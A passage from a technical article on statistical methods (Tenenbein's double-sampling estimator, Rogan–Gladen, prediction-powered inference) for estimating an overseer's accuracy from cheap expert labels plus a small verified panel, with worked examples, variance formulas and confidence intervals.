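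Chen and colleagues derived the same estimator using a different branch of statistics. They replace each cheap score with the average true score of its group, take the mean over all items, and add the average error of these replacements on the items with human labels. Because each replacement is its group's own average, the errors within each group cancel, so the added term is zero and Tenenbein's formula remains. They also show that, in large samples, no other estimator in a broad class has a smaller variance under this design.

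### Where the uncertainty comes from

The estimate can be off because both the panel's rates in the two groups and the groups' shares of the 1,000 items vary by chance. We can calculate separately how much each adds to the estimate's variance.

The agreed group contains about *nw* of the panel's items, so the variance of its rate is about *r*₁(1 − *r*₁)/(*nw*). The disputed group works the same way. Weighting each group by its share, squared because we are dealing with variances, gives a contribution of

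[*w* *r*₁(1 − *r*₁) + (1 − *w*) *r*₀(1 − *r*₀)] / *n*.

The expression in square brackets is the average variance of the true scores within the groups, which is 0.0751 in the example.

The share *w* has variance *w*(1 − *w*)/*N*, and a small change in *w* changes the estimate by *r*₁ − *r*₀ times as much. This contributes

*w*(1 − *w*)(*r*₁ − *r*₀)² / *N*.

The numerator is the variance between the groups, which is 0.0142 in the example. The variances within and between groups add up to the total variance of the true scores, *p*(1 − *p*) = 0.0893.

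Let *K* be the between-group part as a fraction of the total, here 0.0142/0.0893, or about 0.16. The variance of the estimate is then

*p*(1 − *p*) [(1 − *K*)/*n* + *K*/*N*].

*K* is the *reliability coefficient*, the squared correlation between an item's cheap score and its true score. The formula is a weighted average of two simpler variances. With *n* panel verdicts and no cheap scores, the variance would be *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, and with panel verdicts on all *N* items it would be *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*. The cheap scores are useless when *K* is 0 and as good as a panel verdict on every item when *K* is 1.

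For the 1,000 items, the formula gives

0.0893 × (0.841/200 + 0.159/1,000) = 0.000390,

which is a standard error of 0.020. With the same *p*, the panel alone would have a standard error of 0.021. The panel would have to judge about 229 items to match the combined estimate without using any cheap scores, so 1,000 expert labels do the work of 29 panel verdicts.

This *K* is low for an expert who is right 80% of the time, because the overseer is more accurate than the expert. The overseer is right in an estimated 182 of the 260 disputes and wrong in 78, so a dispute usually means the expert made a mistake. The same cheap labels would be more informative if the overseer were the weaker judge. *K* is 0.53 in World B of the previous section, where the overseer is right 80% of the time and the expert 90%, and it is 1 in World C, where the expert is never wrong. All these worlds produce the same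 table of cheap labels, so researchers cannot learn *K* without the panel.

Tzavidis and Lin give an example in which the cheap measurement is much more reliable. The UK Labour Force Survey had recorded 74.1% of 60,000 people as employed, and a validation survey provided correct classifications for 3,000. Of the 2,234 people in the validation sample who had been recorded as employed, 97.5% were, close to the 97.1% for agreed items in our example. But only 2.9% of the 766 recorded as not employed had a job, whereas in our example the overseer is right on 70% of disputed items. The combined estimate of employment is 0.741 × 0.975 + 0.259 × 0.029 = 0.730. *K* is about 0.87, and the standard error is 0.0032, compared with about 0.0081 for the 3,000 correct classifications alone. The correction to the estimate is small and the gain in precision is large, the reverse of the oversight example.

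The variance formula is an approximation for large samples. It treats the number of panel items in each group as fixed at its expected value, but that number varies with the random draw, and allowing for this would add about 1% to the variance in the example. The formula also treats the 1,000 items as a sample from a much larger supply, such as all the answers a model might produce. If the researchers care only about these 1,000 items, the groups' shares are known exactly and the panel has already given verdicts on a fifth of the items, so the standard error falls to about 0.017.

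Erdem (1984), in *Three Phase Sampling for Misclassified Binary Data*, tested an extended version of the estimator, with two cheap classifiers, in much smaller samples. Each simulated study had only 25 accurate measurements, and Erdem ran 100 studies under each of 12 sets of conditions. The average estimate was slightly too low in eight sets and slightly too high in the other four. The variance formula gave values close to the actual variance of the estimates. In one set, the actual variance was 0.0043 and the formula gave 0.0044 on average.

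### How good the expert is

The same data also measure the expert. With yes-or-no verdicts, the expert is right when agreeing with an overseer who is right or disagreeing with one who is wrong. Scaling up the panel's results to the full set gives these estimates:

- both right: 740 × 136/140 = 719 items
- only the overseer right: 260 × 42/60 = 182 items
- only the expert right: 260 × 18/60 = 78 items
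- both wrong: 740 × 4/140 = 21 items

The expert is therefore right on about 797 items. If the two judges' errors were independent, we would expect both to be wrong on about 20 items. The estimate is 21, so there is no sign that they are wrong together more often than chance would predict. This is weak evidence, however, because the estimate is based on only four panel verdicts and has a standard error of about 10.

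To estimate the expert's sensitivity and specificity separately, the researchers need to know which way each verdict went, so they sort the items into four groups by the overseer's verdict and the expert's label. Suppose the 1,000 items and the panel's 200 verdicts divide as follows. The last two columns apply the panel's rate in each group to all the items in that group.

| Group | All items | Sent to panel | Panel says yes | Estimated true yeses | Estimated true noes |
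|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 370 | 72 | 70 | 359.7 | 10.3 |
| Only overseer says yes | 130 | 32 | 24 | 97.5 | 32.5 |
| Only expert says yes | 130 | 28 | 10 | 46.4 | 83.6 |
| Both say no | 370 | 68 | 2 | 10.9 | 359.1 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 106 | 514.5 | 485.5 |

The expert says yes to 359.7 + 46.4 = 406.1 of the estimated 514.5 true yeses, a sensitivity of 78.9%. The expert says no to 32.5 + 359.1 = 391.6 of the estimated 485.5 true noes, a specificity of 80.7%. The overseer's sensitivity, calculated from the same columns, is 88.9%, and its specificity is 91.2%.

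Using only the panel's 200 items, as in the previous section's World D, would give the expert a sensitivity of 80/106, or 75.5%. This is lower than the scaled-up figure because the draw happened to include too many items that only the overseer labeled yes, and most of those are true yeses that the expert missed. Weighting by the full set corrects for this, as it did for the overseer's accuracy.

Sensitivity and specificity are harder to estimate precisely than overall accuracy, because each is calculated from only some of the panel's items. With about 100 true yeses in the subsample, the standard error of the expert's sensitivity is about 4 points. Precision is much worse when one answer is rare. *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms*, a paper on software that uses health records to identify patients with a disease, considers a disease that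 affects 2% of patients. A random sample of 500 patients would include about ten with the disease. If the software found nine of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would extend down to 60%, while the interval for a specificity of 90% would be less than 6 points wide. The same problem would arise in an oversight study of rare flaws in AI outputs.

### Using four groups to estimate the overseer's accuracy

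The four groups can also replace the two in Tenenbein's formula. Adding the entries where the overseer's answer matches the true answer gives 359.7 + 97.5 + 83.6 + 359.1 = 899.9 items, or an accuracy of 0.900 instead of 0.901. The variance formula still holds, but *K* is now the share of the variance in true scores that lies between the four groups. *K* rises only from 0.16 to 0.17, because the overseer's success rate in each dispute group is fairly close to the 70% for all disputes.

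The gain is larger when the judges make more mistakes in one direction. The expert in the first section has 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, and the overseer has 98% and 82%. If half the answers are correct and the judges' errors are conditionally independent, the overseer is right in 44% of the disputes where it alone says yes, and in 93% of those where it alone says no. Combining all disputes into one group hides this difference. With two groups, agreements and disputes, *K* is 0.14, and 200 panel verdicts are worth about 225. Splitting each group by the overseer's verdict raises *K* to 0.31, and the 200 verdicts are then worth about 265. The split costs nothing extra, because the researchers already have both judges' verdicts on every item.

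More groups also mean fewer panel verdicts in each. Dividing the items further, by topic or difficulty for instance, could leave some groups with no panel verdicts and so no rate to apply. Erdem sets the missing rate to zero because groups without verdicts should be rare unless they are very small, but notes that this may bias the estimate downwards. In an oversight study, the rule would count the overseer as wrong on every item in such a group. It makes more sense to merge the group with a similar one. It is also safer to choose the groups before seeing the panel's verdicts, so that nobody can pick the grouping that makes an overseer look best.

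### More categories and more cheap labels

Tenenbein extended the method from two categories to any number in 1972, as Swartz, Haitovsky and colleagues recount in *Bayesian identifiability and misclassification in multinomial data* (2004). Oversight researchers could use the extension when experts grade answers as correct, partly correct or wrong. Suppose an expert grades 600 answers as correct, 250 as partly correct and 150 as wrong, and we estimate from the panel's sample that 85%, 20% and 0% of these groups are fully correct. The estimated share of fully correct answers is 0.60 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.56. The same calculation with the panel's other grades gives the shares of partly correct and wrong answers.

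Hochberg's *On inference from general categorical data with misclassification errors* (a 1976 report, published as a journal article in 1977) extends the approach to tables that classify each unit in several ways at once. It gives both maximum likelihood and least squares methods of estimation. An oversight study might use such a table to examine whether an overseer's accuracy depends on both the subject of a question and the model that answered it.

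Erdem added another layer of cheap measurement. One of the motivating examples was crop surveys, in which satellite images cover a whole region, more reliable aerial photographs cover part of it, and people on the ground check a few places. The equivalent in AI oversight would be a language model that labels every item, an expert who labels some of them, and a panel that judges a subset of the expert's items. The estimator again multiplies the rate of true yeses in each group by the group's estimated share of all items. The variance becomes

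*p*(1 − *p*) [*K*₀/*n*₀ + *K*₁/*n*₁ + *K*₂/*n*₂],

where *n*₀, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of items at the three levels, from cheapest to most accurate, and the three *K*s add up to 1. *K*₀ is the reliability coefficient of the cheapest labels. *K*₁ measures what the better labels add to them, and *K*₂ is the remainder that only the accurate verdicts can supply. In Erdem's worked example, 500 units have the cheapest measurement, 50 of those also have the better one, and 25 of the 50 have the accurate one. The three *K*s are 0.32, 0.44 and 0.25 after rounding, and the 25 accurate measurements do the work of about 52.

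## Other ways to combine the two sources, and their confidence intervals

Most recent papers on AI judges combine cheap and trusted labels with formulas other than Tenenbein's. On the 1,000 items of the last section, two popular ones put the overseer's accuracy at 0.93 and 0.96, where Tenenbein's estimator gives 0.90. All three start from the same counts. The cheap score, which is 1 when the overseer agrees with the single expert, averages 0.740 over the full set. The panel's 200 items divide like this:

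| | Cheap score 1 | Cheap score 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer right | 136 | 42 | 178 |
| Overseer wrong | 4 | 18 | 22 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

### Inverting the error rates

One alternative comes from epidemiology. In *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen pointed out that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease, and gave a correction. In our case the cheap score is the test, and the condition it tests for is that the overseer is right. Let *q*₁ be its sensitivity, the chance that the cheap score is 1 when the overseer is right, and *q*₀ its specificity, the chance that it is 0 when the overseer is wrong. The average cheap score *w* is then

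*w* = *q*₁*p* + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − *p*),

and solving for the overseer's accuracy *p* gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator,

*p* = (*w* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

The panel's items give *q*₁ = 136/178 = 0.764 and *q*₀ = 18/22 = 0.818. The estimate is therefore (0.740 + 0.818 − 1)/(0.764 + 0.818 − 1) = 0.959.

The denominator is *J*, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which we used earlier to measure a judge's skill. For the cheap score, *J* is 0.58. Dividing by 0.58 enlarges every chance error in the numerator by a factor of 1.7, and the specificity in that numerator comes from only 22 items. The estimate can also exceed 100%, and would do so here if the average cheap score were above 0.764, only 2.4 points higher than it is. Ausvet's online calculator, *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, warns that results below zero or above one are inconsistent with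 the assumed error rates.

The method remains popular because the error rates it uses can come from another study or from verified items that differ from the rest. A later section covers the second case.

### Adding the average difference

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced *prediction-powered inference* (PPI) in 2023. The "prediction" is usually a model's guess at the label a human would give, but any cheap score will do. PPI takes the average cheap score for the full set and adds the average difference between the true and cheap scores on the verified items:

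0.740 + (178/200 − 140/200) = 0.740 + 0.190 = 0.930.

This estimator needs no error rates and is unbiased no matter how bad the cheap scores are, provided the verified items are a random sample. Riaño (2026), in *Model-assisted estimation with a training subsample*, identifies it as the difference estimator that survey statisticians have used since 1976.

Although PPI is unbiased, in our example it is less precise than ignoring the cheap labels. The panel's average varies from sample to sample because the overseer is wrong on some items, 22 of the 200 here. The cheap score is wrong on 46, which makes the average difference between the two scores vary more. The variance of an item's difference is 0.194, about twice the 0.098 of the true score alone, and the 1,000 cheap scores don't offset that extra noise.

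PPI improves on the panel alone only if the overseer's success rate is more than 50 points higher on agreed items than on disputed ones. Here the gap is 27 points (97.1% against 70.0%), so PPI does not help. In World B, where the expert is the better judge, the gap is 67 points, and PPI would help. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports the same problem in a simulation. With a crude step function as the predictor, PPI had larger errors and longer intervals than the labelled data alone, though its intervals still covered the true value at close to the stated rate.

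### One formula with different weights

A later version, PPI++, lets the researcher choose how much weight λ to give the cheap scores:

estimate = panel average + λ × (cheap average on all items − cheap average on the panel's items).

For our data this is 0.890 + λ × (0.740 − 0.700). A weight λ of 0 gives the panel's own average, and a weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI. Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that a weight of 1/*J* gives Rogan–Gladen. Tenenbein's estimator also has this form, with λ = *r*₁ − *r*₀, the difference between the overseer's success rates on agreed and disputed items. The standard errors below use the same estimated rates as the last section. The final column gives the number of panel verdicts that would be needed for the same precision without any cheap scores.

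| Method | Weight λ | Estimate | Standard error | Equivalent panel verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel alone | 0 | 0.890 | 0.021 | 200 |
| Tenenbein, tuned PPI++ | 0.27 | 0.901 | 0.020 | 229 |
| Untuned PPI | 1 | 0.930 | 0.028 | 112 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.72 | 0.959 | 0.045 | 45 |

The estimates differ because the methods correct by different amounts for the chance imbalance described in the last section. Agreed items make up 70% of the panel's sample but 74% of the full set. Tenenbein's estimator adds 1.1 points, while PPI adds all four, as if replacing a disputed item with an agreed one always replaced a mistake with a success.

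Rogan–Gladen attributes the shortfall to a difference in the overseer's accuracy. At fixed error rates, each point of accuracy raises agreement by 0.58 points, so four points of agreement correspond to 6.9 points of accuracy. But in a random sample from the same 1,000 items, most of the shortfall comes from chance variation in how often the expert was wrong. With the right mix of items, the bracket in the formula would be zero and all the methods would return the panel's average.

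Papers on PPI usually average the cheap scores over only the items without trusted labels. Doing that with our 800 unverified items would move PPI to 0.940 and Rogan–Gladen to 0.976. The tuned estimate would stay at 0.901, because the best weight would shrink by a fifth and offset the change.

### Why tuning leads back to Tenenbein

In large samples, the variance of the weighted estimate is

(smallest possible variance) + (1/*n* − 1/*N*) *w*(1 − *w*) (λ − λ\*)²,

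where λ\* = *r*₁ − *r*₀ is the best weight. The penalty grows with the square of the distance from λ\*. A difference between two success rates can't exceed 1, and 1/*J* can't be less than 1 for a cheap score that is better than chance. The Rogan–Gladen weight is therefore never closer to the best one than PPI's weight of 1.

Chen and colleagues (see the last section) proved that tuned PPI++, maximum likelihood and their own estimator all reach the smallest variance, that untuned PPI has a larger variance, and that Rogan–Gladen has the largest. The variances are equal only when the cheap score has no errors.

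Their estimator uses the *efficient influence function*. An influence function describes how much each item's data shifts an estimate, and the efficient one belongs to the estimator with the smallest large-sample variance. For yes-or-no scores, this is Tenenbein's estimator, as the last section explained. Untuned PPI uses the cheap score in place of each item's true score, so it treats an agreement as a certain success and a dispute as a certain mistake. The efficient estimator instead uses the success rates the panel found in the two groups, 0.971 for agreements and 0.700 for disputes.

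PPI++ can match this because the cheap score has only two values. Any two points lie on a straight line, so one slope is enough to turn cheap scores into success rates. If the researchers calculate this slope, λ, from the panel's 200 items, PPI++ gives exactly 0.901. Other ways of estimating λ give slightly different answers that converge in large samples.

When the cheap rating has three or more values, its relationship to the average true score may not be linear. Chen and colleagues simulated a cheap rating from 1 to 3 and a continuous true score. All the corrected methods kept their coverage, but when the relationship was curved, estimating a separate mean for each rating gave narrower intervals than PPI++. Tenenbein's group-by-group method is therefore the safer choice if experts grade answers on a scale.

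Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, proved that in large samples a well-tuned PPI estimate is at least as precise as one from the labelled data alone. They also extended the method to true-positive and false-positive rates, so an oversight study could use it to estimate an overseer's sensitivity and specificity.

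Researchers could also train a flexible model on the panel's verdicts to predict whether the overseer is right on each item. Riaño warns that such a model fits its own training items too closely. Its errors on those items then understate its errors elsewhere, and the reported standard error is too small. One remedy is to train the model on part of the panel's sample and use the rest for the correction, but the interval must then also account for the randomness of that split. Using two or four groups fixed in advance leaves little room for this kind of overfitting.

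### Simulated and real tests

Chen and colleagues tested their theory on simulated sets of 2,000 items. They varied the share of items whose true label was yes from 10% to 90%, set the cheap judge's sensitivity and specificity at 60%, 70% or 80%, and gave trusted labels to 1%, 5% or 10% of the items. They ran each combination 1,000 times and computed 90% confidence intervals.

Intervals from the uncorrected cheap labels often missed the true value, while the corrected methods had close to the right coverage. The efficient estimator and PPI++ gave the shortest intervals, typically 35% to 55% narrower than those of untuned PPI. When sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide. Rogan–Gladen was also considerably biased when only about 20 items had trusted labels.

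The team then used real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two AI models' answers and pick a winner. They took three pairings of Claude Opus 4 with another model, each with 414 to 494 votes, and had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judge the same answers. In each of 1,000 random splits, they kept the human votes for 10% of the comparisons and hid the rest.

| Method | Average width of 90% intervals | Coverage |
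|---|---|---|
| Efficient estimator, PPI++, maximum likelihood | 0.27–0.30 | close to 90% |
| Untuned PPI | 0.35–0.44 | slightly above 90% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.76–0.96 | 100% |

An interval 0.76 wide barely narrows down a win rate. Treating the AI judge as correct was worse, because in several cases the resulting intervals never contained the true rate. Even the efficient methods gained little from these judges. With 45 human votes and no AI judge, the usual normal formula gives an interval about 0.25 wide. The test is good evidence about which corrections add the least noise, but it doesn't show that the AI judges were worth using.

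### Weak cheap scores and borrowed error rates

Fiedler studied what happens as *J* approaches zero. The best PPI++ weight also approaches zero, so the estimate relies increasingly on the trusted labels, while the Rogan–Gladen weight 1/*J* grows without limit.

The danger is greatest when researchers estimate error rates on one model's answers and reuse them for another's. Fiedler compared two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma was truly 4.8 points more accurate. Both AI judges were much worse at assessing Gemma's answers, with a *J* of 0.09 and 0.18, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen's. With shared error rates, the Rogan–Gladen estimates put Gemma 33 points behind Qwen using one judge and 22 using the other, and both 95% intervals excluded zero. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but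 the intervals were more than 95 points wide.

PPI++ correctly showed Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at 13 to 15 points, and three of its four intervals lay entirely above the true difference. Fiedler concludes that a very low *J* is a reason to distrust every estimate, regardless of the formula, and recommends reporting *J* with a confidence interval. For our 1,000 items, that interval would be roughly 0.41 to 0.76.

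Fiedler's mathematics questions show that using shared error rates can give a wrong comparison even when the data are consistent with equal *J* for both models. The true accuracy gap was 0.3 points, but the estimates with shared error rates put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind, with intervals that excluded zero.

Another approach accepts a little bias in return for less noise. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) use the same likelihood as Chen and colleagues but restrict the judge's error rates. They use the trusted labels to calculate a 75% credible interval for each error rate (a range that contains the rate with 75% probability, given a prior), then maximize the likelihood within those intervals. This prevents a handful of labels from pushing the error rates to implausible values.

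The constraint reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% on a set of online comments labelled for toxicity and a set of potentially unsafe model outputs. That is roughly what 10% more trusted labels would achieve. Grouping the items by the judge's confidence and constraining each group separately reduced the error by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when trusted labels were scarce.

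The constrained method is risky because its constraint may be wrong. Shen and colleagues show that if researchers fix the error rates at slightly wrong values, collecting more data never removes the resulting bias, while the unconstrained estimate keeps improving. Their theory covers only fixed values, so the evidence for the data-driven ranges they recommend is experimental. With 200 panel verdicts, Tenenbein's estimator seems the better default because its confidence interval is easier to justify. The constrained method makes more sense for a pilot study with a few dozen verdicts.

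### Confidence intervals when errors are rare

The simplest 95% interval, the *Wald* interval, is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For our data it is 0.901 ± 0.039, or 0.862 to 0.940. It relies on the estimate being roughly normally distributed and on the data giving an accurate standard error. Both assumptions are doubtful when a group contains very few errors.

Problems with the Wald interval are most likely to come from the agreed items, where the overseer and the expert share any errors and only the panel can find them. The panel rejected the shared verdict on 4 of the 140 agreed items it reviewed. If the true rate were 1%, about a quarter of such samples would contain no rejections (0.99¹⁴⁰ = 0.24). The estimated error rate and its estimated variance would then both be zero, and the Wald interval would allow for no uncertainty about the overseer's accuracy on all 740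 agreed items. But finding no errors in 140 items is still compatible with an error rate of about 2%, or some 15 mistakes among the 740.

Several other intervals handle this better. The table gives 95% intervals for the overseer's error rate on agreed items.

| Method | 0 errors in 140 | 4 errors in 140 |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0% to 0% | 0.1% to 5.6% |
| Logit scale | undefined | 1.1% to 7.4% |
| Likelihood ratio | 0% to 1.4% | 0.9% to 6.5% |
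| Exact, mid-P version | 0% to 2.1% | 0.9% to 6.7% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 0% to 2.6% | 0.8% to 7.2% |
| Score | 0% to 2.7% | 1.1% to 7.1% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0% to 2.6% | 1.2% to 7.1% |

A *likelihood-ratio* interval keeps every error rate that makes the data at least 15% as probable as the best-fitting rate does. A *score* interval tests each candidate rate using the standard error that rate implies. A candidate rate of 2% implies a standard error above zero even if the sample contains no errors, so the interval cannot shrink to zero width. The *exact* interval uses binomial probabilities directly and guarantees at least 95% coverage, so it is usually too wide. Its mid-P version counts only half the probability of the observed result.

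*Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) showed that the Wald interval's coverage is erratic in far more situations than statisticians had realized. *Two-sided confidence interval of a binomial proportion* (Gillibert, Bénichou and Falissard, 2021) recommends the mid-P interval for most purposes. Both papers deal with a single proportion, whereas the overseer's accuracy combines three: the share of agreed items and the two success rates.

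Chen and colleagues calculate the confidence interval for the combined estimate on the *logit* scale. They convert the accuracy *p* to log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), calculate the interval, and convert its ends back. This gives 0.855 to 0.933 for our data. The interval extends further below the estimate than above it, as it should for an estimate near 1, and can never go above 1. But it uses the same standard error as the Wald interval, so it doesn't fix the problem of a group with no observed errors.

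A Bayesian interval does fix it, and is easy to compute here. The likelihood splits into three separate parts, as the last section showed, so with a beta prior for each unknown, the researchers can simulate the three unknowns independently. They draw random values of *w*, *r*₁ and *r*₀, calculate *p* = *w* *r*₁ + (1 − *w*) *r*₀ each time, and take the middle 95% of the results. With the widely used Jeffreys prior, which adds half a success and half a failure to each group's counts, the interval is about 0.858 to 0.932.

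The choice of prior has some effect when a group has no errors. After 0 errors in 140, the upper limit for the group's error rate is 2.6% with a uniform prior and 1.8% with the Jeffreys prior, so a report should state which prior it used.

Simulations of double sampling support these alternatives. Lee (2010), in *Confidence Intervals for the Difference of Binomial Proportions in Two Doubly Sampled*, compared two groups using a cheap test that gives false positives but never misses a true case. In designs with 100 items in one group, 20 of them verified, and 100 or 200 in the other, the 95% Wald intervals covered the true difference about 92% to 93% of the time on average. Likelihood-ratio intervals covered it 93% to 94% of the time, and score and Bayesian intervals covered it 95% to 96% of the time. Lee preferred the Bayesian interval because the score interval was much harder to calculate.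 *Maximum likelihood estimation of a binomial proportion using one-sample misclassified binary data* (2015) found that, for a single proportion, a modified Wald interval had close to the right coverage but the ordinary one did not.

None of these methods can make up for a very small sample. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) found noticeable departures from the usual large-sample formulas with fewer than 20 labelled items. With the 200 verdicts in our example, the intervals differ by less than a point at either end. The choice between them matters mainly when one of the groups has almost no errors.

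### Items that share an expert

All the standard errors so far assume that the 1,000 items are independent. Suppose 20 experts label 50 items each. A harsh expert will reject many good answers, so that expert's cheap scores will tend to be wrong in the same direction. Experts also usually take the items in their own field, and the overseer may be much better at chemistry than at law. If so, the true scores of one expert's items are correlated too, and 50 items from one field give less information about overall accuracy than 50 from different fields.

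Having the panel check ten random items from each expert's 50 removes much of the first problem. A harsh expert then lowers the average expert label by about the same amount in the panel's sample as in the full set. The estimator uses only the difference between those two averages, so the effect mostly cancels. The second problem remains if the researchers want to generalize to new fields and experts. If they care only about these 1,000 items, the random draw alone justifies the smaller standard error of 0.017 from the last section, no matter which expert labelled which item.

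If the panel checks *m* items per expert, and the errors that one expert's items contribute to the estimate have a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With ten items from each of 20 experts and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.45 and the standard error rises from 0.020 to 0.024. With 50 items from each of four experts and the same correlation, the standard error would be 0.037.

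Researchers don't have to guess the correlation. Each item contributes a small amount *u* to the estimate's error:

*u* = (its group's success rate − *p*)/*N*, plus (true score − its group's success rate)/*n* if the panel judged it.

Under independence, the variance is the sum of the squared contributions, which gives the same result as the earlier formula. To allow for shared experts, we first add up the contributions of each expert's items and then square the totals:

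variance = Σ over experts (Σ of *u* over that expert's items)².

If an expert's labels tend to err in the same direction, their contributions add up before they are squared, and the variance rises. Broska and Howes (2026), in *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference*, derived a variance formula of this type for PPI++, including the case where only some items in each group have trusted labels.

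They tested it on 67,062 frames from 2,266 Japanese television broadcasts. People and a face-recognition system both recorded whether the prime minister was on screen. The true labels of frames from the same broadcast were highly correlated (0.71). The ordinary 95% intervals for PPI++ contained the true share of screen time only 25% to 54% of the time. Intervals that accounted for the grouping by broadcast contained it 93% to 95% of the time in all but one setting. An expert's items in an oversight study would probably be less alike than neighbouring video frames, so the ordinary intervals should miss the true value less often there.

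Coverage was lower, at 88%, only when the researchers labelled 5% of the broadcasts completely and left the others unlabelled. The formula needs a reasonable number of groups with trusted labels, and Broska and Howes offer no correction for when there are few. Spreading the same number of labels over all the broadcasts fixed the coverage and nearly halved the typical error. For an oversight study, this favours verifying a few items from each of many experts over verifying many items from a few experts.

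The method also allows for only one kind of grouping at a time. If several people act as overseers and each judges items from many experts, the items are grouped by both overseer and expert. Broska and Howes leave that case to future work.

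## How much the cheap labels can save

In the running example, 1,000 cheap labels did the work of 29 panel verdicts. Collecting more cheap labels would add little. The variance of Tenenbein's estimate is

*p*(1 − *p*) [(1 − *K*)/*n* + *K*/*N*],

and only the second term shrinks as the number of cheap labels, *N*, grows. With unlimited cheap labels, the variance is 1 − *K* times what it would be with the panel alone, so the cheap labels can improve on the panel by a factor of at most

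1/(1 − *K*).

The saving from cheap labels can be expressed as the number of panel verdicts needed without them divided by the number needed with them, at the same precision. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) treats this ratio as the return on investment of a cheap score. Cheap labels can replace at most a share *K* of the panel verdicts that would otherwise be needed. With the example's *K* of 0.16, 200 panel verdicts combined with unlimited expert labels would be as precise as 238 verdicts alone, compared with 229 for the first 1,000 labels.

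The limit exists because the overseer's success rates on agreed and disputed items are estimated only from panel verdicts, and adding cheap labels doesn't make those estimates more precise.

### Two worlds with 74% agreement

Worlds A and B from the second section produce identical cheap labels, but the labels are much more useful in World B, where a dispute usually means the overseer made a mistake.

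| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer's accuracy | 90% | 80% |
| Expert's accuracy | 80% | 90% |
| Agreement between them | 74% | 74% |
| Overseer right when they agree | 97% | 97% |
| Overseer right when they disagree | 69% | 31% |
| *K* | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Greatest possible gain, 1/(1 − *K*) | 1.20 | 2.14 |
| Standard error, 200 panel verdicts alone | 2.1 points | 2.8 points |
| Standard error with unlimited cheap labels | 1.9 points | 1.9 points |

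With unlimited cheap labels, the standard error is the same in both worlds, because exactly one of the two judges is right in each dispute and a 69–31 split leaves as much uncertainty as a 31–69 split. The gain is larger in World B because its accuracy of 80% is harder to estimate from panel verdicts alone than the other world's 90%.

Researchers often validate a cheap score by reporting how often it matches the true score, but this match rate doesn't determine the gain either. In World A, the two scores match on the 80% of items that the expert gets right. Suppose we ignored the expert and gave a cheap score of 1 to a random 90% of items. These scores would match the true ones 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) and have the correct average, but *K* would be zero. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that a cheap score can be unbiased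 and still useless at any match rate from 50% to just under 100%.

Something similar can happen with a real expert. In the first section's example, where all 100 of the overseer's mistakes fell on items the expert also got wrong, the apparent accuracy of 90% was correct, but *K* was only 0.01. The researchers would need the panel to confirm this accuracy, and the cheap labels would save them almost none of that work.

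*J*, the measure of the cheap score's skill from the last section, is a better guide. Dorner and colleagues showed that when *J* is positive, *K* lies between 4*p*(1 − *p*)*J*² and *J*. That puts *K* between 0.13 and 0.60 in World A, where *J* is 0.6, and between 0.41 and 0.80 in World B, where *J* is 0.8. The gains in their experiments were much closer to the lower limit than to the upper one.

### When the expert is no better than the overseer

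Dorner and colleagues mainly wanted to know how much an AI judge can help in evaluating a new AI model that may be better than the judge. Their mathematics applies to any cheap score, including one from human raters. Let *p* be the average true score and *g* the chance that an item's cheap and true scores match. They proved that if

½ ≤ *g* ≤ *p*,

then *K* is at most ½, and no unbiased estimator can do better than doubling the number of true labels.

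In an oversight study with yes-or-no verdicts, *g* is the expert's accuracy, because the cheap score is correct exactly when the expert is. The limit therefore applies when the expert is right at least half the time but no more often than the overseer.

The proof first uses the Cramér–Rao bound to show that no unbiased estimator can beat the 1/(1 − *K*) ceiling. The bound gives the smallest variance an unbiased estimator can have, based on how much information each observation carries about the unknowns. Here, the bound equals the variance of PPI++ with the best weight.

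Once *p* and *g* are fixed, only the cheap score's specificity can vary, and the largest *K* that the condition allows always occurs at a specificity of 0 or 1. If specificity is 0, the expert repeats all of the overseer's mistakes, and *K* is at most 1/9, for a gain of 1.125. If specificity is 1, the expert repeats none of them, and *K* approaches ½ as both judges approach perfect accuracy.

To see where the factor of two comes from, suppose the overseer and the expert are each right on 900 of 1,000 items and are never wrong on the same item. They agree on 800 items, all correctly, and each is right on half of the 200 disputed ones. The variance of the overseer's correctness is therefore 0 among the agreed items and 0.25 among the disputed ones. The average within-group variance is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, compared with a total of 0.09, so the gain is 1.8. For any shared accuracy *p*, the same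 calculation gives 2*p*, which is always less than 2.

The theorem assumes that the researchers choose the verified items at random, without looking at the cheap scores. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) proposes collecting more human ratings where AI ratings predict them poorly, so the theorem doesn't cover its design. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that accept some bias, such as the constrained likelihood in the last section.

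### Judges who give probabilities

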